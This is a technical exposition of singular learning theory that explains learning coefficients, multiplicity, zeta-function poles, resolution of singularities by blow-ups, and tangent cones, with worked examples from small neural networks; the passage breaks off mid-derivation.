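# Geometric invariants of singularities beyond the real log canonical threshold

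## Singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators since about 2000. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, a positive rational number that measures how much room there is in parameter space around the settings that fit perfectly. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. Two parameters can have the same λ even when the perfect solutions around them are arranged quite differently, so the geometry that λ leaves out may contain information about how a solution works.

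### The model, K(w) and the solution set

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x, w), one for each parameter w, which is a list of d real numbers. In a neural network, w holds the weights, x is an input and y is an output. Suppose the data come from a true distribution q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the model at w, written K(w), is the average of log(q(y|x)/p(y|x, w)) over data drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at w reproduces q. The parameters where K(w) = 0 form the solution set. K(w) is the expected loss L(w), the average negative log-likelihood, shifted by a constant so that its minimum is zero. For a model that outputs a value plus Gaussian noise, K is proportional to the mean squared distance between the model's output and the true one.

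Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix is a d × d matrix that measures how quickly the distribution changes as w moves in each direction. On the solution set, it equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of second derivatives.

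Neural networks violate both conditions. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights coming into the unit and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. Smaller rescalings of this kind also leave it unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and loses rank.

If rescalings like these were the only source of degeneracy, one could drop the redundant coordinates and go back to classical theory. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet told Filan that these generic symmetries are the dull part, and that the theory matters because different regions of parameter space have different kinds of degeneracy. This happens even in the two-weight network in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026), which multiplies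 its input by a, raises the result to the power r and multiplies by b. With r = 2, it computes f(x) = ba²x².

If the true function is x², the solution set is the smooth curve ba² = 1, and near the curve K grows quadratically with distance from it. If the true function is zero, then K = a⁴b² up to a constant factor, and the solution set is the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

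A parameter is a regular point if the solution set is smooth near it and K grows quadratically in every direction that leaves the set. A singular model can have many regular points. Every point on the curve ba² = 1 is regular, as is every point on the line b = 0 except the origin. Points on the line a = 0 are not regular, because K grows only as the fourth power of a away from that line.

### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

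Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over parameters chosen before any data arrive. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the region where K(w) < ε. Watanabe proved that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a positive integer, the multiplicity, which affects only the logarithmic factor. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so that many parameters are nearly perfect. In the reading of Lau and colleagues, when m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the near-perfect region each time ε is halved.

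We can check this with one variable and a uniform prior. If K = w², then K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the second interval is 100 times as long as the first.

With d variables and K = w₁² + … + w_d², the region is a ball of radius ε^(1/2), its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. If only k of the d variables appear in the sum, λ = k/2. In these cases λ is half the rank of the Hessian, but this is not true in general. The online introduction *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives K = w⁴ as a counterexample. Its second derivative vanishes at zero, so the rank count gives dimension zero even though K depends on w.

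For the two-weight network, we can find λ and m by computing the area where a⁴b² < ε on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The condition means |b| < ε^(1/2)/a². Every b satisfies this when |a| is below ε^(1/4), and the permitted range of b narrows as |a| increases beyond that. Integrating over both parts gives a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε and has no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

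### The free energy

After n data points, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data to give the posterior distribution over parameters. Write L_n(w) for the average negative log-likelihood on those n points. The posterior's normalising constant is Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. A lower free energy means that the model and prior together gave the data a higher probability. Watanabe's main theorem describes its growth:

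F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here w₀ is any point of the solution set, and O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

A rough argument shows where λ comes from. If we replace L_n by its expected value L, the integral becomes exp(−nL(w₀)) times ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. The integrand of this second integral is of the same order as φ where K is below 1/n and negligible where K is much larger, so the integral is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this expression gives the second and third terms of the expansion.

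A full proof also has to control the random gap between L_n and L. To do this, Watanabe (2024) assumes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that a constant multiple of K bounds the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio. This assumption holds whenever the model contains the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

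In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. The usual derivation of that criterion approximates the posterior by a Gaussian, which introduces the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Where the Hessian loses rank, its determinant is zero, so the logarithm is undefined and the derivation fails. The parameter count then no longer determines the penalty. According to Watanabe, λ is strictly below d/2 whenever the Hessian is degenerate at some solution where the prior density is positive.

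The learning coefficient λ also determines the expected error of Bayesian prediction, which is λ/n to leading order when the model contains the true distribution. Comparing this error with the error on the training data involves a second quantity, the singular fluctuation.

### Comparing solutions near different parameters

The coefficient defined so far describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient λ(w*) by the same volume law, measured inside a small ball around one parameter w*. The global λ is the smallest local value on the solution set. In the two-weight network with true function zero, the local value is 1/2 at points where b = 0 and a ≠ 0, since K there behaves like a constant times b². It is 1/4 at points where a = 0, including the origin.

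Local coefficients say how the posterior divides its mass between competing solutions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the log odds between a neighbourhood of A and a neighbourhood of B as

n(L_n(B) − L_n(A)) + (λ(B) − λ(A)) log n + lower-order terms.

If the two solutions fit equally well, the first term vanishes and the odds in favour of A grow like n^(λ(B)−λ(A)). For coefficients of 1/4 and 1/2, the odds grow like n^(1/4), which is a factor of 10 at n = 10,000. A difference of 5 between the coefficients gives a factor of 10²⁰ at the same n. When the losses differ, the term linear in n eventually dominates, but a less accurate solution with a smaller λ can hold most of the posterior mass while n is moderate.

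Wang and Murfet tested the idea on small transformers that learn to classify strings of brackets. The training set left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network could therefore fit it perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by merely counting them. They added training strings that raised the estimated λ of the nesting solutions and left that of the counting solutions almost unchanged. All 100 networks retrained on the new data learned to count. Mean accuracy on the omitted strings, which only the nesting rule gets right, fell from 0.310 to 0.004. A second set of strings, meant to raise λ for counting, lowered it everywhere, most of all for nesting. The proportion of nesting networks still rose, as the relative change in λ would suggest.

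These networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, but the theorem is about the Bayesian posterior. Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, likewise use λ to compare solutions statistically, and treat when training moves between them as a question about the optimiser's dynamics.

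### What counts as an invariant

The same network can be written in many coordinate systems, and a quantity that depends on the choice of coordinates gives little information about the solution itself. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under every smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, provided K takes the same values at corresponding points.

Lau and colleagues give a short proof that λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by its Jacobian determinant, which near a given point lies between two positive constants. V(ε) therefore changes by at most a constant factor, so the exponent λ and the power of the logarithm stay the same, although the constant c can change.

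Many measures of the "flatness" of a minimum use the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are not invariant under a change of coordinates. For example, substituting w = 2u turns K = w² into 4u², which changes the second derivative at zero from 2 to 8 without changing the model. The number of nonzero eigenvalues does not change, because at a minimum a change of coordinates with Jacobian matrix J turns the Hessian H into JᵀHJ, and multiplying by invertible matrices preserves rank.

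Despite its invariance, λ depends on the model and the data distribution as well as on the computed function. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the posterior favours the table.

### When the coefficients are equal

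Suppose two parameters compute the same function in different ways internally and have the same local learning coefficient λ. The terms in n and log n then cancel from the posterior odds. Does any other invariant differ between them? Murfet and Troiani (2025) study this question for Turing machines in *Programs as Singularities*. They place the machines in a continuous space of "noisy" machines, so that each program becomes a point in a loss landscape. They regard λ as a starting point for the theory and expect some lower-order terms to play a significant role for programs. Some of these terms persist as n grows. In Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the constant-order part of the free energy is a random variable that depends on the sample.

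"Different internal means" is hard to make precise. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no exact equivalence relation on programs captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". For example, Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor can use division or repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm, and the most natural translation to a Turing machine with unary numbers removes the distinction. Noson Yanofsky proposed in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that an algorithm is a class of "essentially" identical programs, but conceded that deciding which programs are the same is subjective. Murfet and Troiani also work without a general formal definition of a program's internal structure. Exact calculations therefore need concrete substitutes for "algorithm", such as which layers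 of a small network are switched off.

In the two-weight network, only the first layer is off at (a, b) = (0, 1), while both layers are off at (0, 0). The network computes the zero function at both parameters, and each has λ = 1/4, m = 1 and a zero Hessian. Yet the solution set is a single line near (0, 1) and a pair of crossing lines near (0, 0), and no smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other. The two parameters therefore differ in the germ of K, which is K considered only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the parameter. Any quantity computed from K near a point depends only on its germ there.

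If two regular points of the same model have equal λ, then K has the same germ at both, up to a change of coordinates. Around a regular point, one can choose coordinates in which K is exactly x₁² + … + x_k², where k is the number of independent directions that leave the solution set, and then λ = k/2. So no invariant computed from K near the two points can distinguish them, however differently the two networks work inside. Graziani proves a related result for networks with polynomial activations. Near any parameter where, to first order, only the architecture's own symmetries leave the function unchanged, the map from weights to functions is a linear projection in suitable coordinates. This holds even when the function is at certain singular points of the space of functions that the network can express.

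## Resolving a singularity by blow-ups, and its multiplicity

At singular points, K can take infinitely many forms. Direct integration gave λ and m for K = a⁴b², but it is impractical for most functions more complicated than this. Watanabe's general method first turns the volume law into a statement about the zeta function, a function of one complex variable. It then changes coordinates by a sequence of blow-ups until K is a product of powers whose exponents determine λ and m.

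### The zeta function

The zeta function of a model is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where z is a complex number and φ is the prior. The integral converges whenever the real part of z is positive. When z is negative, K(w)^z is very large near the solution set, and the integral converges only if little enough prior volume lies there. The value of z at which convergence fails therefore measures that volume.

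If K = w² and w is uniform between −1 and 1, then ζ(z) is the integral of w^(2z) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2z + 1). The integral diverges for z ≤ −1/2, but the formula is defined for every z except −1/2, so it extends ζ to those other values, with a pole at −1/2. A pole at z₀ has order k if the function grows like 1/(z − z₀)^k near it, so this one has order 1.

Watanabe shows that ζ always extends in this way and that all its poles are negative real numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. In the example λ = 1/2 and m = 1, which agrees with the interval length found earlier.

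Grouping the parameters by their value of K shows how ζ is related to volume. The prior volume where K lies between ε and ε + dε is V′(ε)dε, so ζ(z) = ∫ ε^z V′(ε) dε. If V(ε) = ε^λ for ε up to 1, the integral equals λ/(z + λ), which has a pole of order 1 at −λ. Each extra factor of log(1/ε) in V raises the order of the pole by one, so a pole of order m corresponds to m − 1 logarithms in the volume law.

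Conventions differ. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) integrates K^(−z), which makes the poles positive. Geometers often work with a function f whose square is K, and the threshold of f is then 2λ.

### Normal crossings and Hironaka's theorem

The zeta function is easy to compute when K is a product of powers of the coordinates. Suppose that K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) on the unit cube and that the prior density is proportional to u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The integral splits into d integrals in one variable, and up to a constant factor

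ζ(z) = 1/(2k₁z + h₁ + 1) × ⋯ × 1/(2k_d z + h_d + 1).

Each coordinate with k_j > 0 gives a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The largest pole comes from the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Its order is the number of coordinates that share this ratio, because their factors multiply.

A place where K has this form, up to a nonvanishing factor, is a normal crossing. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates brings every real analytic function to this form. Watanabe uses the theorem as follows. There is a d-dimensional space M, smooth everywhere, and an analytic map g from M to the parameter space. Near each point of M, one can choose coordinates u in which

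K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of g, and b(u) is positive. Away from the solution set g is one-to-one, so the integral over M counts each parameter once. Finitely many coordinate patches cover M when the parameter space is compact. The zeta function is then a finite sum of integrals like the one above, and

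λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all j with k_j > 0,

m = the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at one point.

The pieces cannot cancel at the largest pole, because each contributes with the same sign.

If the prior is positive near the solution set, the exponents h_j come from the Jacobian alone, so the exact shape of the prior affects neither λ nor m. A prior that vanishes at the singular points raises the h_j. Watanabe gives the example of Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This prior is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2.

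Hironaka also showed that a finite sequence of blow-ups produces the map g. The simplest blow-up replaces the origin of the plane with the set of all directions through it and leaves every other point unchanged. We describe a point (x, y) by x and its slope s = y/x, so that (x, y) = (x, xs). In these coordinates the whole line x = 0, called an exceptional curve, maps to the origin, and each point on it represents one direction. The Jacobian determinant is x, because a strip of fixed width in s maps to a wedge that narrows toward the origin. The slope coordinate misses the vertical direction, so a second patch, (x, y) = (ty, y), covers it.

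*Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities* (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026) gives the general rule that blowing up the subspace where r of the coordinates vanish needs r patches, with Jacobian determinant x_i^(r−1) in patch i. For a regular model with K = x₁² + … + x_d², one blow-up of the origin is enough. Setting x_j = x₁s_j for j ≥ 2 gives K = x₁²(1 + s₂² + … + s_d²) with Jacobian x₁^(d−1). The factor in brackets is never zero, so λ = (d − 1 + 1)/2 = d/2 and m = 1, as in classical theory.

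### A cusp in three blow-ups

A harder case is K = (y² − x³)². Up to a constant factor, this is the divergence for a network with weights x and y that multiplies its input by y² − x³, when the true function is zero. The solution set y² = x³ is a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin, where both branches are tangent to the positive x-axis. Fadinger-Held and Windisch resolve the unsquared function, with the roles of x and y exchanged. Squaring it doubles every exponent in the resolved function and does not change the Jacobian.

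The first blow-up substitutes y = xs, which gives y² − x³ = x²(s² − x), so K = x⁴(s² − x)² with Jacobian x. The exceptional curve E₁, given by x = 0, has 2k = 4 and h = 1, so its ratio is 2/4. In the other patch, K = y⁴(1 − t³y)². The bracket is nonzero near y = 0, so the ratio is again 2/4. In the first patch, the cusp has become the smooth parabola x = s². The parabola is tangent to the line x = 0 at s = 0, so this is not yet a normal crossing.

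We make the second blow-up at the point of contact by putting x = sr. This gives K = s⁶r⁴(s − r)², with Jacobian s²r. The new curve E₂, where s = 0, has 2k = 6 and h = 2, so its ratio is 3/6. The other patch gives the same ratio. The lines s = 0, r = 0 and s = r now meet at the origin, so K is still not a normal crossing there, because two coordinates cannot vanish on three different lines.

The third blow-up sets r = sv, which gives K = s¹²v⁴(1 − v)² and a Jacobian of s⁴v up to sign. The new curve E₃, where s = 0, has 2k = 12 and h = 4, with ratio 5/12. It meets E₁ at v = 0 and the original curve at v = 1. In the other patch, s = ru, it meets E₂ at u = 0. At most two curves now meet at any point, and they always cross at an angle, so K is a normal crossing everywhere.

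In the patch with coordinates s and v, the three substitutions combine into x = s²v and y = s³v. Substituting these directly into (y² − x³)² gives s¹²v⁴(1 − v)², which confirms the algebra.

| Curve | Exponent 2k in K | Exponent h in the Jacobian | (h + 1)/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 4 | 1 | 2/4 |
| E₂ | 6 | 2 | 3/6 |
| E₃ | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The original curve | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The smallest ratio is 5/12, and only E₃ attains it. So λ = 5/12 and m = 1.

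A scaling argument gives the same exponent. Replacing (x, y) by (t²x, t³y) multiplies K by t¹² and areas by t⁵. The region near the cusp where K < ε is therefore a scaled copy of the region where K < 1, with t = ε^(1/12), so its area is proportional to ε^(5/12).

λ is 1/2 at every point of the curve except the cusp, because K is the square of a function with nonzero gradient there. The posterior mass near the cusp is therefore larger than near a smooth stretch of the curve, by a factor that grows like n^(1/12). Ignoring constants, this factor is only about 3 at n = 10⁶.

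### Which data depend on the resolution

After the three blow-ups, we can also blow up the point where E₁ and E₃ cross. Near that point, K is s¹²v⁴ times a nonvanishing function, and the Jacobian is s⁴v. The extra blow-up adds a curve with 2k = 16 and h = 6, so the list of ratios now includes 7/16 even though K has not changed.

Yet −7/16 is not a pole of the zeta function. With a smooth prior, each curve in the three-step resolution can produce poles only at −(h + 1 + i)/(2k), where i is a non-negative integer from the Taylor expansion of b(u). For E₃ these are −5/12, −6/12, −7/12 and so on. None of the four curves gives −7/16. The ratios in a resolution are therefore only candidates for poles, and a different resolution can rule some of them out.

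The arithmetic also shows why unnecessary blow-ups do not change λ. In two dimensions, blowing up the crossing of two curves with ratios p/q and p′/q′ creates a curve with ratio (p + p′)/(q + q′), which lies between the two. Blowing up a point on only one curve creates the ratio (p + 1)/q, which is larger than p/q. Neither operation can lower the minimum ratio. Every ratio found during the resolution is also an upper bound on λ. For example, if K vanishes to order M at a point, blowing up that point shows that λ ≤ d/M there.

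The definition of ζ does not involve a resolution, so K and φ alone determine its poles and their orders. In particular, λ and m are the same for every resolution. The other poles are much harder to find. Jaudon (2026), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds and Real Log Canonical Thresholds with Signs*, describes deciding which candidates are actual poles as very difficult in general. He works with an algebraic counterpart of ζ, built from short polynomial arcs instead of an integral, and proves that its largest candidate is always a pole.

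A curve in the plane has a smallest resolution, which every other resolution contains, so the exponents of that smallest resolution depend only on the curve. With more than two parameters, a smallest resolution may not exist. A raw list of exponents from a large model therefore depends on the choices made in the calculation as well as on the model.

The poles also depend on whether the parameters are real or complex. For K = x² + y², the only real solution of K = 0 is the origin, and λ = 1 with m = 1. Over the complex numbers, K factors as (x + iy)(x − iy), which vanishes on two crossing lines, and Jaudon finds that the pole has order 2. A multiplicity from complex algebraic geometry can therefore be wrong for a statistical model, whose parameters are real.

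### The Newton polyhedron and other shortcuts

The divergence K of a real model is rarely a polynomial, but one can often replace it with a polynomial H. If c₁H ≤ K ≤ c₂H for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then the volumes for K and H obey the same law up to a constant factor, so K and H have the same λ and m. For sums of squares H = f₁² + … + f_r², Lin proves that λ and m depend only on the ideal that the f_i generate, which is the set of all their combinations with analytic coefficients. For a network whose output is a polynomial in its input, the f_i can be the differences between the polynomial's coefficients and the true ones. Replacing K makes calculation easier, but it also shows that the pair (λ, m) is coarse, since multiplying K by a factor that stays between two positive constants does not change the pair.

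The Newton polyhedron is the best-known way to predict λ and m without blow-ups. In two dimensions, each monomial x^p y^q of K gives a point (p, q), and the polyhedron is the convex hull of the quadrants above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal from the origin enters the polyhedron at (t, t), the predicted λ is 1/t. The predicted m is the codimension of the face where the diagonal enters, which is 1 inside an edge and 2 at a corner. The construction works the same way in d dimensions.

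For the cusp, K = y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶. The exponents of its three terms, (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0), lie on the line p/6 + q/4 = 1. The diagonal meets that line at t = 12/5, inside the edge, which gives the prediction λ = 5/12 and m = 1 without the three blow-ups.

The method can fail when monomials cancel. If K = (a − b)², the points are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the diagonal enters the polyhedron at t = 1, and the predicted λ is 1. But in the coordinate u = a − b, K is u², so λ is 1/2. The polyhedron depends only on which monomials occur, so it does not reflect their cancellation along the line a = b. Cancellation makes K smaller and leaves more volume where K is close to zero, so the predicted λ is always an upper bound. Lin proves that the prediction is exact when monomials generate the ideal, or more generally under a nondegeneracy condition that excludes harmful cancellation.

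With two parameters, the polygon gives the right λ if t is at least as large as the multiplicity of every root of the polynomials on its edges. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) use this known result in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. In the cusp example, the factor y² − x³ appears twice and t = 2.4, so the condition holds. For (a − b)², the factor a − b appears twice but t = 1, so one must first change coordinates.

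Their algorithm repeats substitutions of the form y → y + bx^p until the polygon passes. Alexander Varchenko's 1976 procedure can run forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify the cases where this happens and prove that fewer than (d_y + 1/2)d_x steps are always enough, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in x and y. The algorithm returns λ but not m.

They know of no algorithm for three or more parameters that avoids resolution of singularities, and the best known bound on the running time of a general resolution grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Fadinger-Held and Windisch reached a practical limit while studying the error made by averaging a car's kilometres per litre over n fill-ups instead of dividing total distance by total petrol. This error is a function of 2n variables. They found the threshold for 4 variables by hand and for 6 and 8 with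 computer algebra, but judged the 10-variable case infeasible on their computer.

Another algebraic approach to finding λ uses the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, the lowest-degree polynomial b(z) for which some differential operator D satisfies D K^(z+1) = b(z)K^z. Programs can compute b(z), and −λ is always one of its roots, but not necessarily the largest. For example, applying the Laplacian to K^(z+1) with K = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² gives (2z + 2)(2z + 3)K^z. The roots are −1 and −3/2, while λ = 3/2, as for any regular model with three parameters. Over the complex numbers, the largest root would be −λ. Over the reals, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no way to tell which root to take.

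### Multiplicity: one weight off or both

The multiplicity m already distinguishes some solutions with equal λ. For example, if a network computes f(x) = abx and the true function is zero, then K = a²b² up to a constant factor. The solution set consists of the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and K is a normal crossing without any blow-up.

At a = b = 0, both coordinates have 2k = 2 and h = 0, so both attain the ratio 1/2, giving λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At a = 1, b = 0, the factor a² is nonzero and becomes part of the nonvanishing function. Only b contributes, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The network computes the zero function at both parameters and has the same learning coefficient, but m differs because both weights are zero at the first parameter and only one is zero at the second.

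To see the extra volume, let a and b run from −1 to 1 and write δ = ε^(1/2). The condition K < ε means |ab| < δ, and the area of that region is

4δ(1 + log(1/δ)) = 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2).

The logarithm comes from the region near the crossing. Each time we halve a, the permitted range of b doubles, so the strip with a between 1/4 and 1/2 contributes as much area as the strip between 1/2 and 1. Every later strip contributes the same area until a reaches δ, and the number of strips is proportional to log(1/δ). Near (1, 0), a stays in a fixed range away from zero, so no logarithm appears.

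Because m counts only curves that meet at one point, an unnecessary blow-up of the origin does not change it here. Setting b = as gives K = a⁴s² with Jacobian a. The new curve also has ratio 2/4, so three curves now attain 1/2. But the new curve separates the two old ones, so at most two of the three meet at any point, and the multiplicity is still 2.

In a chain of L weights with f(x) = w₁w₂⋯w_L x, every solution has learning coefficient 1/2, and its multiplicity m is the number of layers whose weight is zero.

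The multiplicity m does not always distinguish a crossing from a point on a single line. For the network with K = a⁴b², the two lines have ratios 1/4 and 1/2. Only the first is the minimum, so m is 1 at the crossing as well as at (0, 1). A crossing raises m only if both branches have the smallest ratio. In some models this never happens at typical points. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) proves that m = 1 at generic parameters of factor analysis, a model that explains correlated measurements by a few hidden variables.

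### The size of the effect

The multiplicity m appears in the free energy in the term −(m − 1) log log n. At n = 10⁶, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. Raising m from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the free energy by 2.6, which multiplies the posterior odds by 13.8. Reducing λ by 0.19 would have the same effect at that sample size.

The advantage grows extremely slowly. Squaring the sample size, from 10⁶ to 10¹², adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to log log n. Doubling log log n from its value at 10⁶ would take about 10⁸³ data points.

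Constants of comparable size can hide an effect this small. In the network abx, with a square of half-width 1/2 around each of the parameters (0, 0) and (1, 0), the areas where K < ε at ε = 10⁻⁶ are 0.0261 and 0.0022, a ratio of 12. With squares of half-width 0.1, the areas are 0.0132 and 0.0004, a ratio of 33. Changing the neighbourhood therefore changes the ratio by a factor of almost three, more than increasing the sample size from 10⁶ to 10¹² would.

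*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the theorem's O_p(1) remainder is asymptotic and has no explicit bound at a finite sample size. A measured difference of 2.6 in free energy is therefore weak evidence for a difference in m.

Larger multiplicities help less than the formula suggests when the zero weights lie in a chain. For L weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, the proportion of the cube where |w₁⋯w_L| < δ is

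δ × (1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓ^(L−1)/(L−1)!), with ℓ = log(1/δ).

The leading term has a small constant factor, 1/(L−1)!. With ten weights and ε = 10⁻⁶ (δ = 10⁻³), the expression ε^λ(log 1/ε)^(m−1) is about 18 million, though a proportion cannot exceed 1. With the correct constant, the leading term is 0.099. The true proportion is 0.84, because the terms with lower powers of the logarithm still add up to more than the leading term.

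The effect accumulates more reliably across separate parts of a network. Suppose a network consists of r independent copies of abx, each with its own output. The integrals then multiply, so λ = r/2 whether each copy has one weight off or two. The multiplicity m is r + 1 if both weights are off in every copy, and 1 if only one weight is off in each. If each copy contributes a factor of about 12 at n = 10⁶, as in the larger squares above, five copies together contribute a factor of more than 200,000. Sampling noise and constants also accumulate over the copies.

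Simulations in causal inference show a difference of this kind at moderate tolerances. Lin, Uhler and colleagues (*Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*, 2012) studied networks of Gaussian variables in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. They measured the proportion of weight settings for which some correlation that should be visible falls below a threshold. In a chain of p variables, the correlation between the two ends contains the product of all p − 1 weights, while in a star no path has more than two edges. The volume exponent is 1 for both shapes, but the largest multiplicity is p − 1 for the chain and 2 for the star. The simulated proportion was larger for the chain with both 6 and 10 variables. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chain's deeper singularities, although the constants of the two shapes also differ.

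### The leading constant and further poles

The constant c in V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) is the next piece of information after λ and m. In the network abx with prior density φ, the constant near the crossing is 2φ(0, 0), whatever the size of the neighbourhood. Near (1, 0), it is the integral of 2φ(a, 0)/|a| along the part of the line b = 0 that lies inside the neighbourhood. The constant depends on the prior in both cases, and also on the neighbourhood in the second, so it cannot be an invariant of a single parameter without a rule that fixes the prior and the neighbourhood.

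The poles below −λ contain information that is less arbitrary. Consider again K = a⁴b² at the parameters (0, 0) and (0, 1). With a uniform prior on the square, the zeta function is

ζ(z) = 1/((4z + 1)(2z + 1)),

with poles at −1/4 and −1/2. The second pole corresponds to the term −4ε^(1/2) in the area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) found earlier. Near (0, 1), the coordinate u = a√b turns K into u⁴ exactly. A smooth prior then allows poles only at −1/4, −3/4, −5/4 and so on, because the contributions from the two sides of u = 0 cancel at −1/2. The pole at −1/2 therefore distinguishes the crossing from the single line, which λ and m fail to do.

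For special priors, the coefficient of a further pole can be zero. The set of poles that occur for at least one smooth prior does not depend on the choice of prior. Smooth coordinate changes also leave this set unchanged, because they turn smooth priors into smooth priors, so it is an invariant of the germ of K.

Lin gives formulas for the coefficients that such poles contribute to the integral of exp(−nK), but the poles have a tiny statistical effect. In the example, the second term reduces the volume by a fraction ε^(1/4)/2. At ε = 10⁻⁶ this is 1.6%, which changes the free energy by about 0.016, too little to distinguish from the random remainder.

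## Tangent cones of solution sets and of function spaces

For K = a⁴b², the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same λ and m, but two lines of the solution set pass through the first and only one through the second. The tangent cone is an invariant that captures this difference. At a given point of a set, it consists of the limiting directions along which other points of the set can approach that point.

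### Two definitions

Drton (2009), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Singularities*, defines the tangent cone of a set S at a point p as the set of all limits of sequences α_i(p_i − p), where the points p_i lie in S and converge to p, and the α_i are positive numbers. The tangent cone is the tangent line at a smooth point of a curve, and a pair of lines where two curves cross at an angle.

The algebraic tangent cone is defined by equations instead of sequences. With p moved to the origin, each polynomial that vanishes on S has a lowest-degree part, made up of its terms of lowest degree. The algebraic cone is the set where all these parts are zero. For the curves below, the lowest-degree part of the defining equation is enough to determine the cone.

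The curve y² = x² + x³ crosses itself at the origin, forming a node. The lowest-degree part of y² − x² − x³ is y² − x² = (y − x)(y + x), which vanishes on the lines y = x and y = −x. Sequences of points on the curve that approach the origin give the same two lines as limiting directions.

For the real cusp y² = x³, the two definitions give different tangent cones at the origin. The lowest-degree part is y², which vanishes on the whole x-axis. Algebraic geometers call this a doubled line because the factor y occurs twice. Sequences of real points on the curve give only the ray where x ≥ 0 and y = 0, because y² cannot be negative and so the curve has no real points with x < 0. Over the complex numbers, y can be imaginary, so sequences of points give the whole line y = 0.

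Drton proves that the algebraic cone contains the tangent cone. The algebraic cone can be much larger, as in his example of the map from (s, t) to (s² + t², s³ + t³). The image is the two-dimensional region y² ≤ x³ between the branches of the cusp. This region narrows so quickly toward the origin that its tangent cone is a single ray. The algebraic cone is the entire plane, because only the zero polynomial vanishes on the whole region.

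A smooth change of coordinates acts on the tangent cone at a point by an invertible linear map, the Jacobian matrix of the change at that point. The dimension of the cone and the number of lines in it are therefore invariants, but the angles between the lines are not.

### The cone and the first blow-up

Let f be a polynomial whose lowest-degree part f_M has degree M. Substituting y = xs, as in the first step of a blow-up, gives

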